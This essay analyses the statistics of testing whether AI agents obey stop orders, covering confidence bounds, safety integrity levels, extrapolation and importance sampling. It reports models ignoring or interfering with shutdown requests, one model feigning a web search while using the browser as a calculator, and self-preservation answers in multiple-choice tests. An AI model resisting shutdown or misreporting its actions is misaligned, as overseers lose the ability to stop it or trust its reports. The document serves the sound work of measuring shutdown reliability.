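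Across all the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for many purposes. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real behaviour must have come mainly from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This result is encouraging because an environment can be improved, but it also shows that a simulation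 can look real to a model and still produce very different behaviour.

### What it would take to simulate a stop

A similar study of stopping would be valuable, but a random sample of conversations would contain very few emergencies. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Suppose that one message in 10,000 orders an agent to stop and that the agent fails to obey one such order in 1,000. (Both figures are invented, as nobody appears to have published a count of real stop orders.) The failure would then occur once in 10 million messages, 50 times too rarely for the method to measure.

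A developer could instead search its logs for stop orders and replay only those. This would measure failures per stop order rather than per message, which is what a buyer wants to know. It would also avoid the main fault of testing with prompts that have caused trouble before, because the developer would select conversations by what the user asked for, not by how a model responded. The search would have to catch hasty wordings such as Summer Yue's "Do not do that", or the sample would contain only the clearest orders. Even then, 10 million messages would yield about 1,000 stop orders and one expected failure, so measuring much lower failure rates would require other methods.

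The logs would still be an incomplete source of tests. When a user presses a stop button or types a phrase that the harness recognises, the order may never reach the model, which leaves nothing to test a candidate model on. The recorded orders also come from moments when an older model did something that alarmed its user. A new model may go wrong at other moments, and users may then word their orders differently.

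Inserting stop requests into recorded work, as ShutdownMod does, avoids the shortage of real stop orders but makes the test more obvious. A developer could compare how the candidate model responds to the few real orders available and to inserted ones with similar wording, at similar points in similar work. If the model obeyed the inserted requests more often, those results would overstate its obedience to real ones, whether because it recognised the insertions or for some other reason.

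Agents add a further difficulty because their work depends on files, websites and other systems that change. The main forecasting study avoided this by leaving out conversations with attached files and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools in a separate experiment, which used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff.

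The model simulating the tools had the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without these resources, the judge made that mistake 11.6 per cent of the time.

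It is unclear whether the simulation would stay this realistic after a stop request. The original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which is what inserting a stop request causes. If the old agent carried on working, its session contains no record of what happens when an agent tries to end its background processes or cancel a job it has passed on. Simulated tools also cannot show whether a real process ended. A simulation could therefore test whether the agent obeys, but testing the cut-off would still require a drill on the real system.

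The published method also generates only one reply per conversation. In their early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but those experiments were not about stopping. As with ShutdownMod, one reply does not show what the agent does next, so a simulation of stopping should continue until the agent stops or exceeds its time limit.

Outside auditors also lack access to the best data, which are private. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still useful. Recordings such as SWE-chat could serve the same purpose for coding agents if someone keeps them up to date.

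The check after release may be the part most worth copying. Before release, a developer would state how often it expected the agent to disobey a genuine stop order. After release, the harness would log every such order and what the agent did next, and the developer would publish how the actual rate compared with the prediction. With enough orders, this could reveal an agent that behaves worse in use than in tests, whatever the cause and even if it never mentioned a test. But it would do so only after real failures, so people would need a working cut-off from the first day.

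## How many obeyed stops a numerical claim needs

According to the claim in the first section, the mail agent fails on fewer than one stop order in a thousand. Suppose a tester gives the agent 100 stop orders and it obeys them all. Its true failure rate could still be well above one in a thousand, since an agent that fails on one order in 200 would obey 100 in a row about 61 per cent of the time. A test with no failures can only put an upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound falls as the number of orders obeyed rises.

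### The bound for a clean record

Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails on any one order, and assume that the outcome of one order has no bearing on the next. The agent then obeys one order with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* orders with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

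If a system obeys all 100 stop orders in a test, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 2.95 per cent. The 100 clean runs of o4-mini with the clarified prompt were therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent. For *n* orders, all obeyed, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when the failure rate *p* is small. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The mail agent would have to obey 2,995 orders out of 2,995 to show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent.

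If the agent disobeyed once, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester would need about 4,740 orders to support the same claim. Before starting, the tester has to choose the number of orders and how many failures to allow. A tester who sees a failure and then keeps testing until the bound is low enough has given a bad agent several chances to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95 per cent.

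A good agent can also fail such a test. One that disobeys one order in 3,000 does so a third as often as the claim allows, but has only a 37 per cent chance of obeying 2,995 in a row. To pass 95 per cent of the time, an agent can disobey no more than about one order in 58,000. A test that allows a few failures needs more orders but is less likely to reject an agent that meets the claim comfortably.

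The 95 per cent refers to the testing procedure. If a tester used it on many agents that were all worse than the limit, at most 5 per cent of them would pass. To say that a particular agent that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being within the limit, the tester would also need an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the test.

### Stopping as a function called on demand

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use a household fuse to explain two ways of measuring reliability. A fuse lets current through all day, and engineers would measure that function's reliability in failures per hour. It also has to break the circuit when the current is too high, which may happen once in ten years, and the natural measure of that function is failures per demand. An agent similarly works continuously and stops on demand. A year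 of trouble-free work without a stop command adds nothing to the count of obeyed stops.

Ladkin and Littlewood treat the probability of failure on demand as the chance that a program fails on an input drawn at random from those it will receive. This probability depends on how the program is used as well as on the program itself, so the same agent can have different probabilities of failure in two companies whose staff word their orders differently.

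IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems, divides these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Ladkin and Littlewood calculate how many demands a function must meet without failure to show that it is within the upper limit of each level. The standard's own guidance, which Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce, asks for ten times as many:

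| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Ladkin and Littlewood, 95% confidence | Ladkin and Littlewood, 99% confidence | IEC 61508 guidance, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300,000 |

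Both sets of numbers follow from the same formula. Ladkin and Littlewood's numbers are enough to show that a function is better than the worst rate in its SIL band, while the guidance requires it to be better than the best rate in that band. A buyer who reads that a developer tested an agent "to SIL 3" should ask which count the developer used.

The mail agent's limit of one in a thousand is the upper limit of SIL 3. But the standard assigns a level to a complete safety function, and Ladkin and Littlewood point out that software is only ever part of one, because something physical must also happen. An agent's safety function also includes the harness, so a model that obeyed 3,000 stop requests would not make the whole system SIL 3.

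### When the formula applies

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because assessors had told them of developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off a level. They say this generally doesn't work, because the records seldom meet the conditions the formula requires.

A clean record of 3,000 stops supports a bound of 0.1 per cent only if testers detect every failure. If the scoring catches only half of them, the bound is 0.2 per cent. The result also depends on how failure is defined. In ShutdownMod's tests on recorded developer sessions, four models had no non-compliance, but Biyani and colleagues counted separately the replies that neither stopped nor continued the work. These made up 2.0 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies, 1.4 per cent of Grok 4.6's, 0.1 per cent of Fable 5's and 0.0 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If the claim is that the agent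 stops, such replies are failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol had about 60 of them, 20 times the rate that the mail agent's claim allows.

The formula also assumes that each trial starts from the same state. Ladkin and Littlewood contrast a nuclear plant's protection system, which returns to its initial state after each use, with an operating system that runs for months. Everything the operating system has received since it started may affect what it does next, so its whole history counts as a single input, and that exact history will probably never recur. An agent that receives a stop order ten minutes into a new session is fairly close to the protection system, but one that has worked for a week, compacted its context several times and written notes to itself is more like the operating system.

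Ladkin and Littlewood restrict their mathematics to programs that always give the same output for the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may obey an order once and disobey it the next time. The formula still holds despite this randomness if the tester draws situations at random from those that occur in use and runs each one once, because every trial then has the same average chance of failure.

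Researchers dispute whether ordinary software ever meets these conditions. Daniels and Tudor argue that treating runs of a program as independent trials is usually unwarranted. In one of their examples, a program counts its runs in a memory location that can hold no number above 65,535. It works perfectly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that neither their examples nor their other arguments respect the method's constraints. (A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with a fixed chance of failure.) Littlewood and Strigini, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, also defended the use of probabilistic models.

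Ladkin's reply is mathematically right, since a program that carries a counter from one run to the next does not start each run from the same state. But Daniels and Tudor's example is a fair warning, because a tester may not know that the counter exists. Summer Yue's weeks with the toy inbox were reassuring in the same way.

The most demanding condition is that the inputs in the test have the same distribution as those in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, not just similar. They imagine software with a maintenance mode that disables the safety function and is switched on by one particular combination of inputs. The supplier's records don't contain that combination, because nobody uses maintenance mode in normal operation. If a new customer's system occasionally produces it, the software will fail there, even if every other input matches the records.

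A system's rate of failing to stop can change greatly when the inputs change. Fable 5 had no failures in 3,000 Terminal-Bench tests, which would give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent, but it failed to stop far more often in the runs that Biyani and colleagues made without the signature check. The bound was correct for the tests that produced it but did not apply to an operator whose stop requests arrive without the check.

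### Three thousand tests from fifty sessions

Even if the tests resemble real use, they may not be independent. The four models that complied in every test on the developer sessions each took 2,994 tests, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on their rate of non-compliance. But those tests came from only 50 sessions, each used about 60 times, with six wordings at ten positions. If something about a session makes a model obey, such as a simple task with little left to do, the model will probably obey in most of the 60 tests, and the later ones add little information.

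The cautious approach is to count sessions. The model obeyed every stop request in all 50, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8 per cent. This is a limit on the share of all the sessions the researchers could have drawn in which the model would fail at least one of the 60 tests. The 0.1 per cent figure is a limit on the share of individual stop requests that the model would disobey, and it is valid only if the tests are independent.

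The defensible bound on the failure rate for stop requests is between 0.1 and 5.8 per cent, depending on how much failures cluster within sessions. Suppose 5.8 per cent of sessions can produce a failure. If each of those sessions fails in only one of its 60 tests, the failure rate over all requests is 5.8 per cent divided by 60, or about 0.1 per cent. If each fails in half of its tests, the rate is 2.9 per cent, and if each fails in all of them, the rate is 5.8 per cent.

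A clean record contains no failures and so cannot show how they would bunch, but the models that did fail give some indication. Biyani and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole sessions or tasks, which makes an interval wider when failures bunch. Comparing these intervals with the narrower ones that independent tests would give shows how many independent tests each set was worth:

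| Model and dataset | Non-compliance (95% interval) | Tests | Worth about this many independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B, developer sessions | 6.11% (5.03 to 7.21) | 2,994 | 1,900 |
| Kimi K3, developer sessions | 1.80% (1.23 to 2.40) | 2,994 | 2,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, developer sessions | 1.70% (1.10 to 2.38) | 2,994 | 1,600 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, SWE-bench | 3.60% (1.50 to 6.20) | 3,000 | 240 |

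Four models had no failures, and the upper bound on their failure rate depends on how much any failures would cluster. If they would cluster as the other three models' failures did on the same sessions, the bound is between 0.15 and 0.2 per cent, only slightly worse than the naive figure. If they would cluster like DeepSeek's on SWE-bench, it is about 1.2 per cent. Nobody knows which comparison is right, because whatever would make Fable 5 disobey may be quite different from what makes Qwen disobey.

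Resampling cannot answer this for models with no recorded failures. Every resample of their records also contains no failures, so the interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 0. Biyani and colleagues warn that such an interval does not establish zero risk.

The tests shared projects and wordings as well as sessions. The 50 sessions came from 42 software projects, and if projects are the right unit to count, the bound is 6.9 per cent. More seriously, every session used the same six wordings. If these were a random sample of how people order agents to stop, six wordings with no failures would be consistent with up to 39 per cent of all wordings causing a failure somewhere. They were not a random sample, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows that the evidence is thinnest on wording. The published intervals leave out uncertainty about the choice of wordings.

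A tester learns much more from 3,000 sessions with one stop request each, worded by as many different people as possible, than from 50 sessions with 60 requests each for the same money. Repeating a single prompt is the extreme case of too little variety. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs of DeepMind's clarified arithmetic test, which put an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on its failure rate with that prompt in that environment, but those runs amount to only one observation from the range of situations an agent might meet.

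### Rates too low for testing to show

Some safety functions have to be far more reliable than SIL 4 requires. Flight controls, for example, may have to keep the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight down to one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed that a tester running one copy of such a system in real time would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

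Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, 1993. In a passage quoted by Daniels and Tudor, they wrote that even if good design achieved such reliability, nobody would know it until after "a very great deal of operational use". They did not think better statistics would help. Civil aviation instead approves software mainly by checking how its makers developed it, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. Daniels and Tudor answer that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to meet its requirements. AI agents have no comparable standard or record.

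Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. The expected test time is *RKt*/*P*, where *R* is the time it takes to test one input, *K* is how often inputs arrive in use, *t* is the length of the mission and *P* is the acceptable chance of failure during it. A flight control system receives ten inputs a second. If a system instead receives one input a month, and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days.

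They did not think this would often help. Nobody can choose how often a system receives inputs, and slow systems usually take longer to process each input. The tester also has to check whether each result was right, which may take longer than the run. Their paper was about real-time systems, and the systems that qualify are usually not real-time.

Stopping an agent fits the exception quite well. People rarely order an agent to stop, and software can run and score tests on recorded work without anyone watching. If each test takes a minute, the 2,995 tests for the mail agent take about 50 hours on one machine, and the 30,000 for SIL 4 take about three weeks. Testers can also run many copies at once. ShutdownMod ran 63,000 tests, more than twice the number in Ladkin and Littlewood's table for SIL 4, although they were spread over seven models.

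Even the flight-control standard could plausibly be tested on this basis. If an agent receives one stop order a month and has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing to stop during any ten hours, it will disobey about one order in 14 million. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 41 million obeyed orders, which 1,000 machines could test in about a month at one minute per test.

A drill on the complete system is slower. If the tester has to wait ten minutes for the longest timer to run out, 2,995 drills take three weeks on one copy. That is still practical if the drills run automatically, but not if each one needs an engineer and an outside provider.

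The main obstacle is therefore finding enough realistic cases, not running enough trials. Nobody has 2,995 realistic emergencies to test with, let alone 41 million. With the invented figures in the previous section, 10 million messages would contain about 1,000 real stop orders. If a candidate model obeyed all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3 per cent, three times the mail agent's limit. Inserted requests can make up the shortfall, but only if they represent the real ones.

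Suppose that the tests represent 99 per cent of the stop orders an agent will receive, and that the other 1 per cent arise in situations nobody thought to include. If nothing is known about those situations, the agent might fail in all of them, so the developer cannot claim a failure rate below 1 per cent, however many tests the agent passes. To claim a failure rate of one in a thousand, the developer would have to show that well over 99.9 per cent of real stop orders resemble the tests, and more tests of the same kind cannot show this.

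Emergency orders are probably overrepresented among those the tests miss. An operator who shouts at an agent at night, during an unfamiliar failure, is more likely to produce a combination that the test designers missed than one who cancels a routine task. Failure to obey an emergency order also does the most harm.

### Evidence from before the test

A clean run of 100 obeyed stops is more convincing for an agent whose five predecessors all passed long tests than for one that nobody has tried before, but the formula gives both the same bound. Bayesian methods take such earlier evidence into account. The tester first states how plausible each possible failure rate is (the prior), then updates it with the test results.

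If the tester starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible, then after *n* obeyed stop commands there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), almost the same as the earlier bound. Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95 per cent confidence as a chance of more than 19 in 20 that the claim is true, which is nearly correct under this starting assumption.

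Under the same prior, the probability that an agent that has obeyed *n* orders will also obey the next *n* is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is just over a half. After obeying 3,000 orders, an agent has only about an even chance of obeying all of the next 3,000. A company that expects to give it 30,000 more should not be surprised by several failures, even if nothing about the agent or its work has changed.

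A more favourable prior works like extra obeyed orders. One form of prior is equivalent to adding 2,000 successes before the test begins, so the mail agent would need only about 1,000 real ones. Expressed this way, a buyer can see that the developer's prior makes up two thirds of the evidence and ask what it is based on.

Another approach assigns some probability to the system never failing. Suppose there is an even chance that an agent is perfect, and that otherwise it fails on 1 per cent of orders. After 300 obeyed orders, the probability that it is perfect is 95 per cent. If the initial probability were 10 per cent, the same 300 orders would raise it to only 69 per cent. So the initial probability can matter more than the test. Daniels and Tudor describe work by Littlewood and others on "possibly perfect" software, in which the initial probability comes from verification, such as a mathematical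 proof that a program meets its specification.

No such proof exists for a large language model's response to a stop order, so a high initial probability of perfection would have little behind it. A cut-off is more promising. Daniels and Tudor accept that a software interlock with no memory of earlier runs might satisfy the assumption of independent trials. A small program that ends a process whenever it receives a valid signal comes close to that description, and its developers may be able to prove parts of it correct. Testers can therefore support a number for the cut-off more firmly than one for the model's compliance, at least until the cut-off has to rely on outside providers. (Multiplying the two probabilities would need a further argument, because a single cause might defeat both.)

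### After the model changes

A count of obeyed stops applies to the version of the system that was tested. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier results. For agents, changing the prompt, tools or harness can matter as much as changing the model. In Palisade's tests, moving an instruction about shutdown from the user's prompt to the system prompt made Grok 4 interfere with shutdown more often.

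If every small update required the full set of tests again, a developer who releases one each week would need 2,995 new tests a week, which is feasible for recorded work but hardly for full drills. Bayesian methods allow a shorter retest by taking the old version's record into account. Suppose that record was excellent, and the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an update has damaged the agent's willingness to stop. If the damage would make it disobey one order in 20, then 92 stop orders, all obeyed, reduce the chance of such damage to one in a thousand. If it would disobey only one in 200, the same assurance takes 940. A short retest is therefore much more likely to catch a large change than a small one.

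The 10 per cent figure is the weak point of this argument, because a good record for one generation may not carry over to the next, as Grok 3 and Grok 4 showed. A developer could estimate the figure by checking how often past updates of the same size changed stop-test results, but few have probably kept such records.

Repairing a failure also changes the system. Suppose an agent disobeys ten of 10,000 orders, and the developer retrains it until it obeys those ten. It now has no known failures, but that is much weaker evidence than if it had obeyed all 10,000 at the first attempt. Daniels and Tudor make the same point about ordinary software, where they would expect further defects to appear in the next 10,000 hours. The agent may also have learned to obey those ten orders without becoming more obedient in general.

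Engineers have tried to predict the reliability of repaired software from how quickly it improves as they fix its bugs. Butler and Finelli tested this approach on data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the flight-control standard, and because rarer failures take longer to find, finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

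A developer who repairs an agent after a failed test therefore needs stop orders for the next count that come from situations not used in the repair. The old orders are still useful for checking that the repair worked. But each round of repairs uses up some of the few realistic emergencies available.

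## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

A tester who only counts how often an agent obeys stop commands treats a command it had a one-in-a-million chance of disobeying the same as one it had a one-in-ten chance of disobeying but happened to obey. Measuring those probabilities would give the tester more information from the same situations, which the tester could use to try to estimate how often the agent will fail across a much larger number of situations. Researchers have developed several ways to do this for language models. Nobody appears to have published a study applying any of them to stop commands, but testers could adapt most of them.

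### Two kinds of rarity

An agent can disobey one stop order in 10,000 for two different reasons. Models choose their words partly at random, so the agent may have a one in 10,000 chance of disobeying in every situation. Or it may always disobey in one situation out of 10,000 and never in the rest. An operator who gives 10,000 orders in different situations should expect one failure on average from either agent. A tester who repeats one order in the same situation 100,000 times will almost certainly catch the first agent, but will catch the second only if that situation happens to be one where it disobeys.

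The difference also matters in an emergency. If the first agent disobeys, the operator can repeat the command and the agent will probably obey. The second agent will keep disobeying as long as the situation stays the same.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the estimation problem for language models and studied only rare situations. They asked how often a random input would make each of three tiny models produce a particular token next. The models always chose their most probable token, so all the rarity came from the inputs. Wu and Hilton found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They picked tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, explained below, did best. A second method, which fits a probability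 distribution to the model's internal numbers and estimates the rate from its tail, did less well but still beat direct sampling.

Many ordinary-looking inputs also have a small chance of producing a bad reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. These figures are little evidence of how models respond to stop commands, which are not requests for harmful help, but they show that one good reply is weak evidence that the next 10,000 will all be good.

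### Extrapolating from the worst situations

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if the query didn't produce it when run once. They then measure how quickly this probability rises among the worst queries, and extend the trend to predict how likely the behaviour would be on the worst queries in a larger set.

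Let *p*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Among the worst queries, the score should follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of *n*:

ln(1/*n*) = *aψ*(*n*) + *b*, so *ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

The method fits *a*, which is negative, and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives −ln *p*(*n*) = *Cn*^(−*k*), where *k* = −1/*a* and *C* = e^(*b*/*a*).

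An invented example shows what this means in practice. Suppose a tester measures an agent's chance of disobeying in 1,000 situations. In the worst 1 per cent the chance is at least 10⁻⁴, and in the single worst it is 10⁻³. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 has multiplied the exponent by three quarters, from 4 to 3, and the formula predicts that every further factor of ten will do the same:

| Share of situations | Chance of disobeying is at least | Basis |
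|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | predicted |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | predicted |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% | predicted |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as the highest flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the largest values approaches one of three shapes as samples grow. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel. They justify this choice mainly by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, so the case for the method depends heavily on how accurate its forecasts turn out to be.

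To test the Gumbel forecasts, researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times as large. The forecasts of the highest probability in the larger set were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. With 1,000 queries, the average error of the Gumbel forecasts fell to a factor of between 16 and 29. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

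Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply when each query gets a single answer, which is closer to what an operator wants to know. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 stop orders has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 86 per cent. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries for sets of up to 500,000 were off by a factor of about 20.

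An error of this size may be tolerable here, though it would make a forecast useless for most engineering. If the mail agent must disobey fewer than one order in 1,000 and the forecast is one in a million, the true rate would be within the limit even if it were 20 times the forecast, or one in 50,000. With a forecast of one in 5,000, the same error would mean a true rate of one in 250, which exceeds the limit.

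Another experiment in the same paper seems to be the closest anyone has come to forecasting disobedience. Jones and colleagues wrote about 100,000 system prompts giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions. Thirty-three were about self-preservation, including one on whether the model would resist changes that meant temporarily shutting it down. Across these and 74 other questions, on seeking power and copying itself elsewhere, forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by only about 15 per cent, but forecasts of how many system prompts would make the model prefer a bad answer were off by a factor of about 11. The experiment did not test whether the model would stop working when told to, and Jones and colleagues accept that its answers may not reflect its behaviour in more open-ended settings.

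A tester could apply extrapolation to stop requests inserted into recorded work. Unlike counting obeyed stops, it requires running each situation repeatedly. If the worst situations fail about once in 10,000 runs, measuring their failure rates takes tens of thousands of runs each. Testing 1,000 situations would then take tens of millions of runs, although the tester can use fewer for situations that are clearly not among the worst ten.

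Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated sampling by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence from the model's own token probabilities. Models in ShutdownMod answer with a command in a fixed format, so a developer might be able to calculate the probability of the command to defer in the same way. But this would miss the many cases in which a model silently continues its work, because it can do that in too many ways to calculate the probability of each.

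### Importance sampling

The other way to reduce the amount of testing needed is importance sampling, which means making failures more common in a controlled way and then correcting the estimate for that increase.

Suppose that an agent disobeys a particular order once in 10,000 runs. In 8 runs out of 100,000 it replies that it will finish first, and in 2 it refuses. A tester who runs it 1,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure at all. So the tester alters the model until it gives each of these bad replies 10 per cent of the time, and runs the altered model 1,000 times. Each failure then counts only as much as its weight, which is the probability of that reply from the original model divided by its probability from the altered one:

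| Reply | Probability, original model | Probability, altered model | Weight | Times seen in 1,000 runs | Times seen × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will finish first | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 100 | 0.08 |
| Refuses | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 100 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to 0.1, and dividing that by the 1,000 runs gives 0.0001, the correct rate. The actual counts would vary by chance, so the estimate would have a standard error of about 8 per cent. Direct sampling would need about 1.7 million runs to be as precise.

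In general, if *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities of reply *x* from the original and altered models, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* runs is:

(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all *k* replies

The tester can work out the weights without knowing the failure rate in advance. A language model gives a probability for every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply.

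The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every reply the original can. In practice, the altered model must also produce the important failures reasonably often. Suppose the agent has a third way of disobeying, by carrying on without mentioning the order. The original model does this in 3 runs out of 10,000, but the altered model does it in only 1 out of 100,000. In 1,000 runs, the tester will almost certainly never see it and will report a rate of 0.0001 when the true rate is 0.0004. In the 1 per cent of tests of this size where it does appear, it has a weight of 30 and pushes the estimate up to about 0.03, 75 times the true rate.

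*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It is a particular danger for stop tests because making a model more defiant would be a natural way to alter it. A defiant model refuses openly, but many of the failures in ShutdownMod involved no open refusal.

A method can also miss every failure and return an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling over inputs often does this for the rarest events. They propose a way to score estimates that allows for zeros and lets the user decide how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Their own estimation method generally did better when both errors were penalized about equally, but an older one that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more.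 For a stop mechanism, penalizing underestimates more seems more appropriate, since they may put an unsafe product into use, while overestimates may delay a release.

### Steering a model towards the failure

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular request. They make the altered model by steering, which means changing the model's activations while it runs. They subtract the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction makes the model more likely to help with harmful requests.

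Stronger steering produces more failures, but it also makes the steered model less like the original, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or steer only the first part of the reply and let the original model finish it. They choose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling across all their experiments, which also covered flattery and invented facts. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

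These comparisons cover only failures common enough to find by direct sampling, because they leave out requests for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no failure. Even when direct sampling does find failures, it measures their rate imprecisely. Ten failures in 10,000 runs are compatible with any true rate from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. One published estimate, 5 in a trillion, may be right but is too low to check by direct sampling.

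Angell and colleagues also had Grok 3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02 per cent to 45 per cent. Direct sampling on a subset of 100 requests confirmed that wording had a large effect. In 100 tries per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the original requests and 61 per cent of the worst rewordings. If stop orders are similarly sensitive to wording, as the ShutdownMod results suggest, a precise estimate for one wording is a very poor guide to the failure rate for another.

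Estimates of the failure probabilities of many requests can be used to forecast how likely new requests are to exceed a given probability. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of requests whose failure probability is at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds *τ* is 1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30 per cent of their reworded requests and reliably predicted the results for the other 70 per cent. But this method predicts no chance of exceeding the highest failure probability in the test, so forecasting worse cases still requires a fitted tail like that of Jones and colleagues. Importance sampling can supply the probabilities needed to fit that tail.

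To apply this to stopping, a tester could collect replies in which a model obeyed a stop request and replies in which it did not, calculate the direction that separates them, and steer the model towards disobedience. Qwen 3.8 27B would be a good first subject because its parameters are public and it disobeyed often enough in ShutdownMod to provide several kinds of examples. Only the developers of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 could do this with those models, because steering requires access to a model's internals. The method could test a single reply unchanged. To test an agent over several steps, a tester would have to multiply the weights from every step and simulate the agent's environment, which Angell and colleagues have proposed but not tried.

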